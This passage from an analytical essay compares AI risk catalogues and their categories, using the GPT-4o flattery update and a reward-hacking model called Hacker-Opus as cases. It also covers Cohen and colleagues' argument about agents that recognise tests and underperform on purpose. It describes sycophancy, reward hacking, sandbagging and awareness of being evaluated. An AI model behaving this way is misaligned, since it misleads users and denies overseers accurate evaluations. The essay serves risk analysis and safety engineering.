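| Slattery and colleagues | AI pursuing goals in conflict with human goals | The part played by users' ratings |

Five of the seven schemes can classify the failure, and all five connect it to the objective, but this agreement is shallow because their categories suggest different remedies. Amodei's scalable oversight category calls for better judgments than a quick thumbs-up. The white paper's category focuses on the moment when OpenAI changed the reward. The repository's category suggests a system with aims of its own, although flattery requires only a habit that earned approval.

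Under Behzadan and Munir's security survey, it would count as an attack on the reward signal if a group of users deliberately rated flattering answers highly to spoil the model. Users who meant no harm could produce identical training data and an identical model. Classifying by the attacker's intent helps in deciding whom to block, but engineers repairing the model face the same problem either way.

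The repository's causal classification is harder to apply. OpenAI's staff added the ratings and the model produced the flattery, so the cause could be human, AI or a combination. The harm was unintentional. The timing is unclear because the faulty training happened before the update's release, the harm came afterwards, and the ratings came from people using ChatGPT. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that dividing risks clearly into before and after deployment does not suit models that companies repeatedly update. They have not yet tested whether independent users would classify new risks the same way.

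Gipiškis and colleagues object that the repository mixes causes with effects, because some of its areas of harm, such as AI system failures, cause other harms. Their own taxonomy has a similar problem. For RL, it separates faults in the reward signal from poor robustness after training, but places reward hacking under robustness, even though a policy that hacks its reward is doing what the reward favors. Filing the GPT-4o update under robustness might lead engineers to add more varied conversations when they needed to change the reward.

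### What separate entries for opacity and rewards can hide

Both catalogues list opacity and reward failures separately. This is reasonable, since different specialists work on them and either can occur without the other. For example, the price-setting programs in the simulated markets were readable tables, but they still produced results nobody wanted.

But flawed rewards and opaque policies multiply each other's effects. Suppose 20 of a company's policy updates are trained with a flawed reward. If the policies are readable, reviewers catch 90 percent of the flawed updates, and the company releases 2. If the policies are opaque, the company has to rely on tests that catch half, and it releases 10. Better reward design that halves the number of flawed updates would prevent 1 bad release if the policies are readable and 5 if they are opaque. A register that lists rewards and opacity separately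 would show neither the fivefold difference in bad releases nor the greater value of better rewards when policies are opaque.

Opacity also makes it harder to choose a remedy. Gipiškis and colleagues note in an appendix that a lack of transparency can make it difficult to tell which technical failure caused a problem, and that several failures often combine. It was hard to tell, for example, which failure led InstructGPT to give advice on stealing from a grocery store. Slattery and colleagues say their repository could not capture interactions between risks.

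Hacker-Opus is a stronger example of the combined effect of flawed rewards and an opaque policy than the GPT-4o update. Ordinary testing could miss what flawed rewards had taught Hacker-Opus, but engineers could have looked for the reward-seeking directly if the policy had been readable. In the GPT-4o case, a test for flattery could have exposed the problem without anyone understanding the network.

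Cohen and colleagues' argument that some agents cannot be tested safely also depends on a combination of properties, since the agent must have a long horizon, be highly capable and recognize tests. Gipiškis and colleagues list deliberate underperformance in evaluations and awareness of being tested as separate entries. A reader who assessed each entry by itself could miss the argument, because neither ability is very dangerous in an agent with harmless aims.

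### Using a catalogue as a checklist

The best case for broad catalogues is that a checklist makes engineers less likely to overlook a risk. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that avoiding such oversights is the main challenge in identifying risks, and that engineers should assume they are fallible. For this purpose, they consider a complete list more important than elegant categories, and they warn that their own list is not exhaustive.

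The repository provides some evidence that engineers need such help. The lists it draws on cover an average of only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most comprehensive covers 20. Slattery and colleagues also found that people use one word for different risks and different words for the same risk. For example, "privacy" can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

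The catalogue's size limits how often a team can review it. At five minutes per entry, a team would need about 144 hours to consider all 1,725 risks, but only two hours for the 24 subdomains. For a coding model that changes every five hours, repeating even the two-hour review after each change would take a large share of the team's time. A team could do the full review once and repeat the relevant part whenever it changes the reward, the tools or the users.

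Neither catalogue ranks its entries, so the team also has to decide which risks matter for its system. Methods such as AMLAS-RL suit that step better because they start with one system's requirements. Engineers could use a catalogue to find a possible failure and a safety case to show how they have dealt with it.

A checklist is also of little use if ticking an item doesn't lead to any action. The AI Standards Lab had listed flattery as a form of specification gaming in 2024, before the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI's staff knew of the risk, but they had no test for it that could stop the release.

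Standards could turn an entry into such a requirement. Formal safety rules usually require engineers to consider the state of the art, and Gipiškis and colleagues cite Article 8 of the European Union's AI Act as an example. They argue that knowledge of the risks in their catalogue should count as part of the state of the art, even when countermeasures are still experimental. If regulators agreed, a developer could not excuse a listed failure by claiming nobody had foreseen it.
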